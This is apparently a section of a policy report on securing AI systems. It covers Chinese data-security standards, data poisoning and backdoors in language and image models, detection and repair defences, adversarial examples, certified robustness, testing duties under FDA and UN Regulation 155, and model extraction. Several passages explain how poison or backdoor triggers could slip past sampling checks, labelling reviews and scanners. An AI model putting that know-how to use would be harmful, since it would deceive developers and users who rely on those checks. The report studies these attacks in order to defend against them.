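Three Chinese national standards, all in force since 1 November 2025, describe what a developer should check. The prefix GB/T marks a standard as recommended, so it doesn't bind a company by itself. GB/T 45654, which sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services, still matters to anyone who has to file because, according to its introduction, it supports filing, registration and testing. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

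In 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation issued two companion standards with more detail. GB/T 45652, *Security Specification for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training and Fine-tuning Data*, covers how developers collect, process and use data, and GB/T 45674, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Security Specification*, covers labelling.

Most of the checks refer to a list of 31 risks in an appendix to GB/T 45654. Eight concern content contrary to "socialist core values", which ranges from inciting subversion to obscenity and harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are grossly inaccurate answers and answers of no help in sensitive uses such as medical information.

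Before collecting from a source, the developer samples it, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Only the first 29 risks count towards this limit. After collection, the developer samples the data again and must not train on a source that exceeds the same limit. The developer then filters all the remaining data with keywords, classification models or manual spot checks, and an assessor tests the result.

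| What is under test | Size of sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | At least 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Safety labels | Every item | Batch void if more than 5% fail |
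| The model's answers | At least 1,000 questions by hand, and at least 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Poison in the training data | Not fixed | None; the check is optional |
| Backdoors in the model | Not fixed | A method and records must exist |

A "source" can be a single web domain, a data supplier or a whole open dataset. A developer who downloads a collection drawn from a million websites can test it as one source, so a malicious site inside it would not be tested separately. GB/T 45652 also requires every source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, which limits a developer to 100 sources per type. A crawl of the open web could hardly meet that rule if each site counted as a separate source.

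Several requirements would help after someone discovers poison. GB/T 45652 requires each sample taken from a website to carry the page's address, and requires developers to keep separate, labeled training batches so that they can trace the contents. GB/T 45654 forbids developers from using bought data unless it comes with the seller's commitments on its source, quality and safety, plus supporting documents. The American NSA only advises buyers to consider asking for something similar.

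### The people who label the data

For generative AI, labelling (the standards call it annotation) mostly means writing example answers to prompts or ranking several answers from best to worst. Developers fine-tune models on the results, so an annotator is well placed to plant a backdoor, as was the technician who added scans to the hospital's archive.

GB/T 45674 divides data labelling among four roles. A labeller writes the label, a reviewer checks it, an arbitrator settles disagreements, and a supervisor checks samples of everyone's work. Different people should label and review a task. All of them must be trained and pass an exam before they start, and the organiser must cancel the access of anyone who leaves or loses their qualification. The labelling platform must log what each user does. When someone corrects a label, the record must show the old and new versions, who wrote each one,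 and when.

How much checking a label needs depends on its purpose. *Functional* labels teach the model to perform tasks, while *safety* labels teach it to handle dangerous requests. Every safety label needs approval from at least one reviewer, and the organiser must throw out a batch if more than 5% of its safety labels fail. For functional labels, a person only has to check a sample from each batch. Inaccurate labels go back for correction, and a batch found to contain illegal content is void.

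The standard recommends that safety labels make up at least 3% of the total, with at least 200 for each risk, or 6,200 for all 31 risks. In a typical dataset, then, the great majority of labels may get no more than a spot check, and the standard doesn't specify its size. An annotator who wanted to hide a trigger would have a better chance of avoiding detection by putting it in the functional labels. An annotator who recruited the reviewer as an accomplice could also defeat the check on safety labels.

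### The clauses on poisoning

GB/T 45674 lists data poisoning among the problems it addresses but has no separate clause on it. GB/T 45652 covers poisoning most directly and describes two attacks. In one, the attacker adds many mislabelled or irrelevant examples to make the model worse overall. In the other, the attacker adds examples with particular features so that the model gives wrong outputs for particular data, a description that fits backdoors.

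The standard says developers "should" (宜) test for such data and repair or remove it. In Chinese standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" (应) marks a requirement. The assessment section also makes the item optional, so a developer can skip the test and still comply. An assessor who does check the item looks in the system logs to see whether the developer identified any poison.

GB/T 45654 uses stronger wording for the finished model, which developers "shall" regularly inspect for backdoors. They must also deal with any they find, for example by fine-tuning or machine unlearning (adjusting the weights to remove something the model has learned). This item is compulsory in the assessment, but the assessor checks only that the developer has a detection method and has kept records of using it. The standard doesn't specify a method, a minimum effort or a pass mark, so a weak scan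 that finds nothing satisfies it as well as a thorough one.

### What a sample of 4,000 can find

Suppose a training set contains 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. This is roughly the situation of the largest models in the 2025 experiments by Souly and colleagues, if documents average 1,000 tokens. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 contains at least one poisoned document is

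1 − (1 − 250 / 260,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.0038, or about 0.4%

On average, an inspector would encounter one poisoned document in 250 repeats of the manual check. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, the sample would need about 3.1 million documents. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take one person about 78 working years, compared with five weeks for 4,000 documents.

The automated check samples at least a tenth of the data, or 26 million documents, including an average of 25 poisoned ones. That sample is large enough, but the software looks for the listed risks, and a poisoned document may contain none of them. For example, the gibberish that Souly and colleagues planted was neither illegal nor discriminatory.

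Even if a checker marked a poisoned document as unacceptable, the dataset could still pass. The manual test allows 160 failures in 4,000, and the automated one allows 520,000 in 26 million. The 5% limit on each source is looser still. Applied to the whole dataset, it would allow 13 million bad documents, or 52,000 times the number of poisoned ones. Measured by tokens, the ratio is lower, about 31,000, because the poisoned documents were longer than average and made up 0.00016% of the tokens.

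A limit of 5% would be too high even under the older assumption that an attacker must contaminate a fixed percentage of the data. *Spear and Shield in the Battle over Data* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a report for China Youth Daily, mentions research in which contaminating 2% to 3% of a model's data could make it confuse wolves with sheep.

The test still suits its purpose. A regulator who wants to limit illegal content needs to know roughly what proportion of the data is illegal, and a sample gives a good estimate. If 4% of the sample fails, the true figure is probably within 0.6 percentage points of that, whether the dataset holds a million documents or a billion. A few hundred offensive pages among 260 million would hardly change a chatbot's behaviour, so tolerating them makes sense. CSET's translation mostly renders the Chinese word *anquan* as "safety" instead of "security" because, according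 to a note in the translation, the standard concerns accidents and unforeseen problems more than deliberate sabotage.

Sampling also works much better on small datasets. The hospital's million scans included 250 manipulated ones, and a random sample of 4,000 would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. A radiologist would still have to recognise it, and the rules would have to make a single manipulated scan grounds for an investigation.

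### Enforcement since April 2026

On 30 April 2026 the CAC began a four-month campaign against "disorder" in AI applications. Its first phase covered missed filings, unsafe training data practices and data poisoning, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). The CAC's *First Phase of the Campaign against Disorder in AI Applications* (2026) reports that by early July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and taken down nine open-source datasets. It describes the nine only as breaking the rules, so the count doesn't measure how much poison the inspectors found. The office in Jiangsu province opened a channel for reporting data poisoning, and the developer DeepSeek added anomaly detection to its data collection and preparation.

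Part of this effort targets the web pages chatbots retrieve rather than their training data. In March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed how an industry insider used cheap software to flood the web with invented reviews of a smartwatch that didn't exist. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the watch, and three days later several were. China Media Project (2026) explains that the technique, generative engine optimisation, influences what chatbots retrieve and endorse. A chatbot that looks up web pages while answering can repeat such a falsehood without any change to its weights, so inspecting its training data would not prevent this.

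Chinese commentators often use "AI poisoning" to mean both tampering with training data and mass-producing fake web pages. *Tackling "AI Pollution" Takes Both Prevention and Control* (People's Daily, 2026) defines the term as adding malicious samples to training data, and describes both hidden triggers and mass-produced fake pages. It also says that standards, responsibilities and supervision for data are still being developed. Fake pages can later become poison in the narrower sense if a developer collects them to train the next model.

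CSET doubts that the stricter parts of GB/T 45654 are enforceable, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release models. The requirement to inspect for backdoors looks especially hard to enforce, since an assessor who reads records cannot independently tell whether the inspection was any good. The requirement's value depends on the technical methods developers have for finding backdoors.

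### Filtering and anomaly detection

A filter avoids the limits of sampling by examining every document and discarding the suspicious ones. Chinese developers already filter training data for content. A data annotator told Zhang and Wang that his team spot-checks open-source data by hand, then runs a model over all of it to score grammar, relevance, values, safety and factual accuracy. Such a scan might catch gibberish, but it would be less likely to flag a fluent, harmless-looking paragraph that contains a trigger.

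Filtering out part of the poison makes an attack harder but doesn't necessarily prevent it. If an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents to survive and the filter catches a share *c* of those that reach it, the attacker must get 250 / (1 − *c*) documents as far as the filter. That is 2,500 for a filter that catches 90% and 25,000 for one that catches 99%. Adding such a filter would raise the 190,000 comment attempts implied by Graf and colleagues' estimate to 1.9 million or 19 million, which would be much easier for a website's operators to notice.

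The catch rate is the uncertain part of this calculation because developers measure it on poison they know about, and an attacker can choose a style that the filter misses. In Graf and colleagues' test, for example, fluent false claims mostly survived rewriting.

False alarms matter less for web text than for medical scans. If a filter wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, the developer of the model trained on 260 million documents loses 260,000 of them, few enough to delete unread. A hospital can't safely delete flagged scans without review, because the scans that software scores as most unusual often come from patients with rare diseases, and deleting them would make the model worse for those patients.

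Anomaly detection searches for examples that differ from the rest, so the developer does not need to know what the poison looks like. In one common approach, the developer trains a model on the suspect data and records the internal numbers it computes for each example. Poisoned examples may form a separate group in these numbers, because the model has learned to react to the trigger they share. A clustering program can look for such a group. A spectral method finds the direction in which the numbers vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it.

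The spectral method depends heavily on how common the poison is. Suppose clean examples have a standard deviation of σ along some direction, and the poisoned ones, a small share *ε* of the total, lie at a distance *d* from the clean average. The poison then adds about *εd*² to the variance in that direction. For this to match the ordinary variance σ², the distance must be about

*d* = σ / √*ε*

If 5% of the data is poisoned, a distance of 4.5 standard deviations is enough. That distance rises to 63 standard deviations for the 250 scans among a million, and to about 1,000 for the 250 documents among 260 million. A method that works well in an experiment with 5% poison may therefore fail completely on a real dataset.

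The formula also suggests searching within small groups. In the hospital scenario, the manipulated scans concerned particular demographic groups. If they were all among 20,000 scans from one group, they would make up 1.25% of it, and the distance needed to detect them would fall to about nine standard deviations. The hospital can do this only if its records include age, sex and the other relevant characteristics, and if it thinks of the right grouping.

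### Scanning a trained model for backdoors

A buyer who has the weights but not the training data can only examine the model. Ordinary tests are of little use for finding backdoors. The 1,000 or more questions that Chinese assessors ask a model, for example, would reveal a backdoor only if one of them happened to contain the trigger.

For image classifiers, a scanner can try to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible answer, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that answer when added to any of a set of clean images. Forcing a wrong answer on all the images normally takes a large change, so if a small patch is enough for one answer, that patch may be the trigger. The comparison is most reliable when the model has many possible answers. A model that labels scans only "suspicious" or "clear" gives just two results to compare, and one answer may be easier to force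 even if the model hasn't been poisoned.

The search is harder in language models because a trigger can be any phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and a scanner that tested a million every second would need about four years to try them all. The people running it also wouldn't know which output to look for, since the backdoor might produce gibberish, a dangerous command or a slightly biased recommendation.

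*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents a scanner that relies on the fact that backdoored language models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then tests phrases from those fragments, looking for characteristic changes in the model's outputs and in its attention, the mechanism by which it weighs different parts of a text. The scanner recovered working triggers from a range of models without advance knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour.

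This is a substantial improvement over guessing, but the backdoors in those models came from fine-tuning. A model may memorize poisoned documents less strongly if it trained on only a few hundred of them, once each, among hundreds of millions during pre-training. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so a company that uses a model only through an API can't run it. A positive result is strong evidence of a backdoor because anyone can test the recovered trigger on the model. A negative result doesn't rule one out, and an attacker with the same scanner can test a backdoor against it before releasing the model.

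### Training again on clean data

GB/T 45654 lists fine-tuning as one way to deal with a backdoor, but the evidence for it is mixed. Training on clean data weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor, while Hu and colleagues' command-running backdoor survived it. A developer who knows the trigger can fine-tune on examples that pair it with correct answers, then check whether the trigger still works. Without the trigger, the developer can't tell whether the fine-tuning succeeded.

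Deleting the poisoned examples and retraining from scratch is more reliable but costs as much as the original training. The Chinese standards require records of where data came from, which would help the developer decide what to delete.

Developers usually save copies of the weights during training, and could restart from the last copy made before the poison arrived. This helps if all the poison came in one late batch. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the training data, however, the first will appear on average after only 0.4% of the training, so developers would have to repeat almost all of it.

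### Voting among models trained on separate slices

The methods so far all depend on recognising poison. A developer can instead limit the influence of any single example by dividing the training data into separate slices, training one model on each, and using the models' most common answer. Levine and Feizi (2021) proposed this method in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee.

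Suppose the hospital divides its million scans into 1,000 slices of 1,000. It assigns each scan by computing a hash of the image, so adding or removing one scan affects only one slice and therefore at most one vote. For a particular patient, 640 models vote "suspicious", 300 vote "clear" and 60 vote "unreadable". What an attacker wants is for "clear" to win. In the worst case, each poisoned scan turns one vote for "suspicious" into a vote for "clear", which reduces the lead by two. The original lead is 340, so the number of poisoned scans that the result can withstand is

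(640 − 300) / 2 = 170

At 170 additions or removals, the vote would be tied at 470 each, so the guarantee covers 170 if the hospital resolves ties in favour of "suspicious" and 169 otherwise. It holds however the attacker designs the scans. Replacing a scan is both a removal and an addition and can affect two slices, so the same lead protects against only 85 replacements.

A guarantee against 170 manipulated scans doesn't cover the 250 in the scenario. To cover those, the winning answer would need a lead of at least 500 votes, for example 740 to 240. The models are likely to agree that strongly about an obvious tumour, but much less likely to do so about a faint early one, which was the attacker's target. The vote might still hold, though this is no longer guaranteed, because 250 scans spread over 1,000 slices leave most affected models with only one or two each, probably too few to teach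 a backdoor.

Levine and Feizi's results also depended strongly on the difficulty of the task. On MNIST, whose training set has 60,000 simple images of handwritten digits, they could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, they could guarantee the same share against nine.

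This defense requires training, storing and running 1,000 models. Training them need not take 1,000 times the computing power, because each one trains on only a thousandth of the data, but every new scan has to pass through all of them. The larger drawback is lower accuracy. A model trained on 1,000 scans will usually be much less accurate than one trained on a million, and voting recovers only part of the difference. Using fewer slices makes each model more accurate but lowers the maximum guarantee. With 100 slices, the defense can never protect against more than 50 additions.

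The method is hardly practical for large language models. Dividing 260 billion tokens into 1,000 slices leaves 260 million for each, which by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model of 13 million parameters, a thousandth the size of the original. Such small models write poorly, and 1,000 of them would rarely produce the same sentence to vote for. Voting suits classifiers with a short list of answers and plenty of data. It also suits the last stage of training, where a developer could start every model from the same trusted base and divide only the fine-tuning data. The guarantee would then cover poison in that data, but all 1,000 models would inherit any backdoor in the base model.

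## Manipulated inputs, and tests of robustness

Clean training data does not protect a model from evasion. The best-tested defences either train the model on altered images or take a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of each image, and both usually make the model less accurate on ordinary images. A regulator who requires robustness therefore has to decide how much to require, and against which attackers.

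### How a small change crosses a decision boundary

A classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each answer. The border between two regions is a decision boundary. To a computer, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, and an attacker can adjust any of them.

Take a very simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "suspicious" if the total exceeds a threshold. The numbers run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, or grey levels. Suppose every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. Changing one number by one grey level moves the total by only 0.000004. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise every number that has a positive weight and lower every number that has a negative one, so that all the tiny effects add up:

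150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

A viewer wouldn't notice a change of one grey level, but the resulting shift of 0.59 in the total could easily push it past the threshold. If the same changes went up or down at random, most would cancel out, and the total would typically move by about 0.0015, 388 times less. A model can therefore be accurate on images with ordinary noise and still fail against an attacker. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) gave this explanation. Deep networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many behave almost like one when the changes to the input are small.

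Making a model larger does not by itself protect it against manipulated inputs. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested three sizes of an image-search model on images whose pixels had been changed by at most three grey levels. Without a defence, all three scored below 1.6% on mean average precision, a measure of how well a search ranks the right results.

An attacker can also make large changes to a few input values. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies in which altering one or very few pixels was enough to change a model's answer. The effect is strongest in low-resolution images, where each pixel matters more, and Morshed and colleagues criticise the field for relying too much on toy benchmarks. The review is therefore weak evidence about hospital scans with millions of pixels.

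Other attackers alter physical objects rather than the digital file. Vassilev and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers misled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, and a face recognition system with printed eyeglass frames. These changes are visible, but a passer-by would see only a scruffy sign or odd glasses.

### Adversarial training

Researchers write adversarial training as a min-max problem:

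min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* of *L*( *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* + *δ*), *y* ) ], with every |*δ*<sub>i</sub>| ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is a training image and *y* is its correct label. The attacker's change to the image is *δ*, and *δ*<sub>i</sub> is the change to the image's *i*-th number. The attack budget *ε* is the most that any number may change. The model is *f*<sub>θ</sub>, with weights *θ*, and the loss *L* measures how wrong its answer is. E is the average over the training data.

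For each image, the training software searches for the permitted change that increases the loss most, usually in several small steps. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image, and repeats both stages throughout training. If the search takes ten steps, this requires roughly eleven times the computing power of ordinary training.

The search is approximate, so a stronger attack may find a change it missed. The model also learns to resist only the kind of change it was trained on. Training against changes of four grey levels gives little assurance that the model will resist changes of eight, or a sticker. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that a model can overfit to one type of attack.

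### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no attack below a stated size changes the model's answer. Randomised smoothing made such guarantees practical for large image classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the method's standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The system makes many copies of an incoming image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability that it gets the runner-up. The result then cannot change as long as the attacker's change is shorter than

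*R* = (*σ*/2) ( Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>B</sub>) )

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28.

The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of the original image overlap with those of the altered one. A change of length *r* shifts the distribution of copies by *r*/*σ* standard deviations. For any underlying classifier, this shift can't lower the winning class's probability below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − *r*/*σ*) or raise the runner-up's above Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>B</sub>) + *r*/*σ*). *R* is the length at which these two limits are equal.

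With *σ* = 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.1, the radius is

*R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

A radius of 0.64, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in the image, changes each number by 0.64 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0017, or about 0.42 of a grey level. An ordinary image file can't store a fraction of a level. Some changes an attacker could actually make compare with the radius as follows.

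| Change to the image | Length | Covered by a radius of 0.64? |
|---|---|---|
| One grey level in a tenth of the numbers | 0.48 | Yes |
| A faint shadow of 10 × 10 pixels, 9 levels darker than its surroundings | 0.61 | Yes |
| One black pixel turned white | 1.73 | No |
| The whole image 10 levels brighter | 15.2 | No |
| A sticker of 20 × 20 pixels that changes each number by half the range | 17.3 | No |

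Such a guarantee appeals to regulators because it still holds when somebody invents a better attack. An assessor can also check it without knowing how the classifier works. But it doesn't cover the sticker or the change in lighting, because both change the image by far more than the radius, and somebody could make either change at the road sign itself.

The faint shadow shows a different problem, because a shadow like that on a chest scan could be an early tumour. If the system labels the healthy scan "clear" with a radius of 0.64, it must also label the scan with the shadow "clear", because the difference between the two scans is smaller than the radius. The formula measures the distance in pixels, not what the change means. A larger certified radius is therefore not always better, and a regulator who demanded the largest one could make a cancer detector worse. The same problem occurs in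 text, where deleting the word "no" from a radiology report changes very few characters but reverses the finding.

The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is right, so a wrong answer, such as a missed tumour, can still have a valid certificate.

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, or about 127 grey levels, is enough to hide most faint details in an image. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photographs. To estimate the classifier's probabilities, they ran it on 100,000 noisy copies of each image. A test laboratory can run that many, but a busy hospital would have to settle for far fewer copies and a smaller radius. Formal verification, which analyses the network itself instead of sampling its answers, avoids the noise, but Vassilev and colleagues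 report that it scales poorly to large networks.

### Current scores

Developers compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The leaderboard reports each model's clean accuracy, on unaltered images, and its robust accuracy, the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of these models with ordinary models that had no adversarial training. The table gives the most robust model on each of three tests.

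| Test | Largest change to any number | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4 levels | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories, small images) | 8 levels | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories, small images) | 8 levels | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |

On ImageNet, the attack makes the most robust model misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. The last column overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same design and found an average loss of 8.5 percentage points. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these scores may understate what developers can now achieve.

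A buyer pays for robustness on every image but benefits only when someone attacks. Suppose the best ordinary model gets every attacked ImageNet image wrong, and a share *q* of all images are attacks. The robust model gives more correct answers overall only if

62.1*q* > 12.2(1 − *q*), or *q* > 16%

The threshold is still 12% with a gap of 8.5 points instead of 12.2. Few hospitals or car makers would expect nearly that many attacks. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equal, and an attacker would choose the most damaging ones. One missed stop sign may matter more than a thousand misidentified dog breeds. The case for adversarial training therefore depends on how much harm a successful attack could do, and a developer who expects only occasional, minor attacks may reasonably do without it.

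High robust accuracy also doesn't mean that a model categorizes images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a study of robust ImageNet classifiers, including 17 from the RobustBench leaderboard. Robust accuracy doesn't cover accidental changes to inputs either. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give the example of a hospital upgrading its X-ray machine, which changes the look of every image.

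### What a duty to test can specify

If a law requires only that a product be "robust", the product's maker can choose an easy test. To prevent that, the law or a standard it cites has to specify several details of the test.

The threat model describes the attacker, including what they know and what they can alter. A clinic that wants to inflate insurance claims can change any pixel in the scans it submits, but it doesn't have the weights of the model that reads them. An outsider has to break into the hospital's network before changing anything. Testing a model against one of these attackers provides little evidence of how well it would withstand the other.

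The attack budget limits how much the attacker may change. A limit measured in grey levels suits an image file that someone edits on a computer. For a road sign, the budget should limit the size and position of a sticker, and the tests should cover different distances, angles and lighting. Every product passes if the budget is too small, but if it is too large, the altered image may really show something else, like the scan with the faint shadow.

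A fixed public test suite, in which testers carry out a set list of attacks, is cheap and allows products to be compared, but makers will train their products to resist those particular attacks. Defences that do well against familiar attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to those defences. A sensible duty would therefore combine a fixed suite with time for an independent expert to attack the particular product.

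A pass mark for the scan reader should set minimum rates for detecting tumours and for clearing healthy patients, on both clean and altered scans. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because if 1% of patients have cancer, a model that labels every scan "clear" is 99% accurate, and no attack can change its answer. A test on 1,000 altered scans with tumours would estimate a detection rate of about 62% to within three percentage points, so the pass mark shouldn't depend on smaller differences.

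Finally, the duty should include rules for when to test again. Retraining changes a model's decision boundaries, so an old result may not apply to the new weights. Repeating every test after a minor update would be expensive, but a maker could run the fixed suite automatically after each update and bring back the expert after a major change.

Robustness tests should cover the whole product. Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15 of the EU AI Act regulates systems, whereas researchers mostly test models. A hospital, for example, may check incoming files and have a radiologist read every scan, and these safeguards can stop an attack that would fool the model on its own.

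### Medical devices and vehicles

Device regulation in the United States and UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity both require manufacturers to deal with attackers, but they specify few of these details for attacks on AI.

| Detail | US medical devices | Vehicles under UN Regulation 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding statute; guidance on tests is optional | Binding condition of approval |
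| Threat model | The maker's own; draft guidance names evasion | A list of threats, plus any other relevant risk |
| Attack budget | None | None |
| Test suite | Fuzz tests, penetration tests and others | Whatever tests are "appropriate and sufficient" |
| Pass mark | None for evasion | None for evasion |
| Retesting | At regular intervals, for example yearly | After changes that affect the approval |

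FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), final guidance reissued in February, gives the most detailed advice on testing devices. It recommends that makers submit evidence from fuzz tests, which feed malformed or unexpected inputs to a program, and from penetration tests, in which experts try to break in. The penetration test report should give the testers' expertise and independence, along with the test's scope, duration, methods and findings. If an outside firm did the work, the agency wants its original report. The rules on who tests and what they disclose are sound, but the testing section does not mention attacks on AI models.

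The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices does name evasion. It suggests adversarial training and strict checks on inputs, and tells makers to explain how they manage any loss of accuracy. But its minimum tests are again only fuzz and penetration tests. A fuzz test that changes pixels at random is poorly suited to finding adversarial examples. In the simple classifier above, random changes were 388 times less effective than chosen ones. A penetration test could include evasion, but only if the maker puts it in scope.

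The draft's future is unclear. The FDA placed the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026. It has since put AI guidance among its priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. In a separate discussion paper published in August, the FDA (2026) asks for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI.

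The FDA completed separate guidance on updates in August 2025. A maker can submit a plan for future changes with its application. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the maker can then release the listed updates without a new filing if it follows the plan exactly, including its tests. The plan would be an easy place to require repeat evasion tests. If it leaves them out, a retrained scan reader could reach hospitals without being retested for evasion.

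UN Regulation 155 has more legal force. The European Union has applied it to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to nearly all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2024. Japan and other parties to the underlying UN agreement apply it too, but the United States is not a party. A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system. It must then assess the risks to each type of vehicle, reduce them and test the protections before an authority approves the type. The authority or its technical service also runs its own tests on a vehicle. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

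The regulation's annex lists threats such as false messages, forged satellite positions and malicious software updates, but not adversarial examples. The duty to consider "any other relevant risk" might cover them, but the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a stop sign touches no component of the car. A manufacturer could argue that the sticker is a matter of general road safety, like mud on the sign. An approval authority could answer that somebody designed the sticker to mislead the car's electronics.

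The authorities could settle this by adding altered signs and road markings to the annex. A useful test would put a complete vehicle on a track. Fooling the classifier in one photograph does not prove that the car would drive through the junction, because the car's camera records a sign in many frames and the car may also have a map that shows the speed limit.

### Attacks with no realistic route to harm

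Manufacturers reasonably object to making such tests compulsory. With access to the weights and enough time, a researcher can find an adversarial example for almost any image classifier. If each one counted as a defect, nobody could lawfully sell such a product. Many of these attacks also assume that the attacker can edit the exact pixels a model receives. An attacker with that much access could cause harm without fooling the model, by interfering with a car's brakes or deleting a scan from a hospital's archive. On this view, a purely digital attack with no realistic route to harm should create no liability.

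Real fraud cases give the objection some support. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a US identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People used masks, deepfakes and pictures of others to claim unemployment benefits. US prosecutors later said that one man had used wigs to get past the service in a $2.5 million fraud. A company that tested only against invisible pixel changes would not have been prepared for these attacks.

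But the objection applies much more to some products than to others. A fraudster who uploads a photograph to prove their identity controls every pixel, and so does a clinic that submits its own scans to an insurer. Digital attacks are the realistic threat in these cases. Drivers who rely on a car's camera are at risk mainly from what people can do to the road, but digital tests are still a cheap way to find weak points there before expensive track trials.

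A duty to test need not make makers liable for every failure. If every adversarial example they found counted as evidence of a defect, they would have a reason not to look for any. A law could instead require makers to test against plausible attackers, record the results and act on serious findings. They would be liable if they skipped the tests or ignored a practical attack, but a laboratory result alone would not prove fault. Morshed and colleagues also propose rules on robustness testing and the disclosure of incidents.

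Someone still has to decide which attacks are plausible. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) rates each attack by how feasible it is for a particular attacker, how often it succeeded in published experiments and how much damage it would do. The product's owner answers a questionnaire about the system, and software ranks the risks. Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six applications and report close agreement with experts. Its weakness as a basis for a legal duty is that the owner supplies the answers and would gain from describing every attack as difficult. An independent assessor should therefore check the answers, and again whenever the product's use changes. For example, an attack on the scan reader that once required a break-in becomes much easier if the hospital starts accepting scans that patients upload from home.

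## Copying a model through its outputs, and technical limits on it

In model extraction, the model works as intended, and the harm comes from what a customer does with its answers. Making the model more reliable therefore doesn't help, and most available defences also make the service less useful to honest customers.

### From queries to a working copy

Suppose a rival firm wants to copy the hospital's scan reader. It can start by submitting chest images from a public collection as queries, because the scan reader will supply the diagnoses. A careful firm would submit many scans near the decision boundary, where each answer reveals the most about the boundary's position.

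The firm then collects the answers, and it learns more from a probability than from a label alone. Scans rated 55% and 99% suspicious both get the label "suspicious", but the probabilities show that the first is much closer to the model's decision boundary. The owner could slow the copying by returning only labels, but radiologists would lose a score that helps them decide which scans to read first.

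To train the copy, the firm adjusts its weights until its probabilities match the original's as closely as possible. A common way is to minimise

average over *x* of Σ<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) log( *p*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) / *q*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) )

Here *p*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) is the probability the original model assigns to answer *k* for scan *x*, and *q*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) is the copy's. The sum is zero when the two models match exactly.

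Finally, the firm measures agreement, the share of new scans on which both models give the same answer. If the original is right on 90% of scans and the copy agrees with it on 95%, the copy's own accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. Accuracy matters to a firm that wants to sell the copy, while an attacker who wants a stand-in for preparing evasion attacks cares about how closely it matches the original, including its mistakes.

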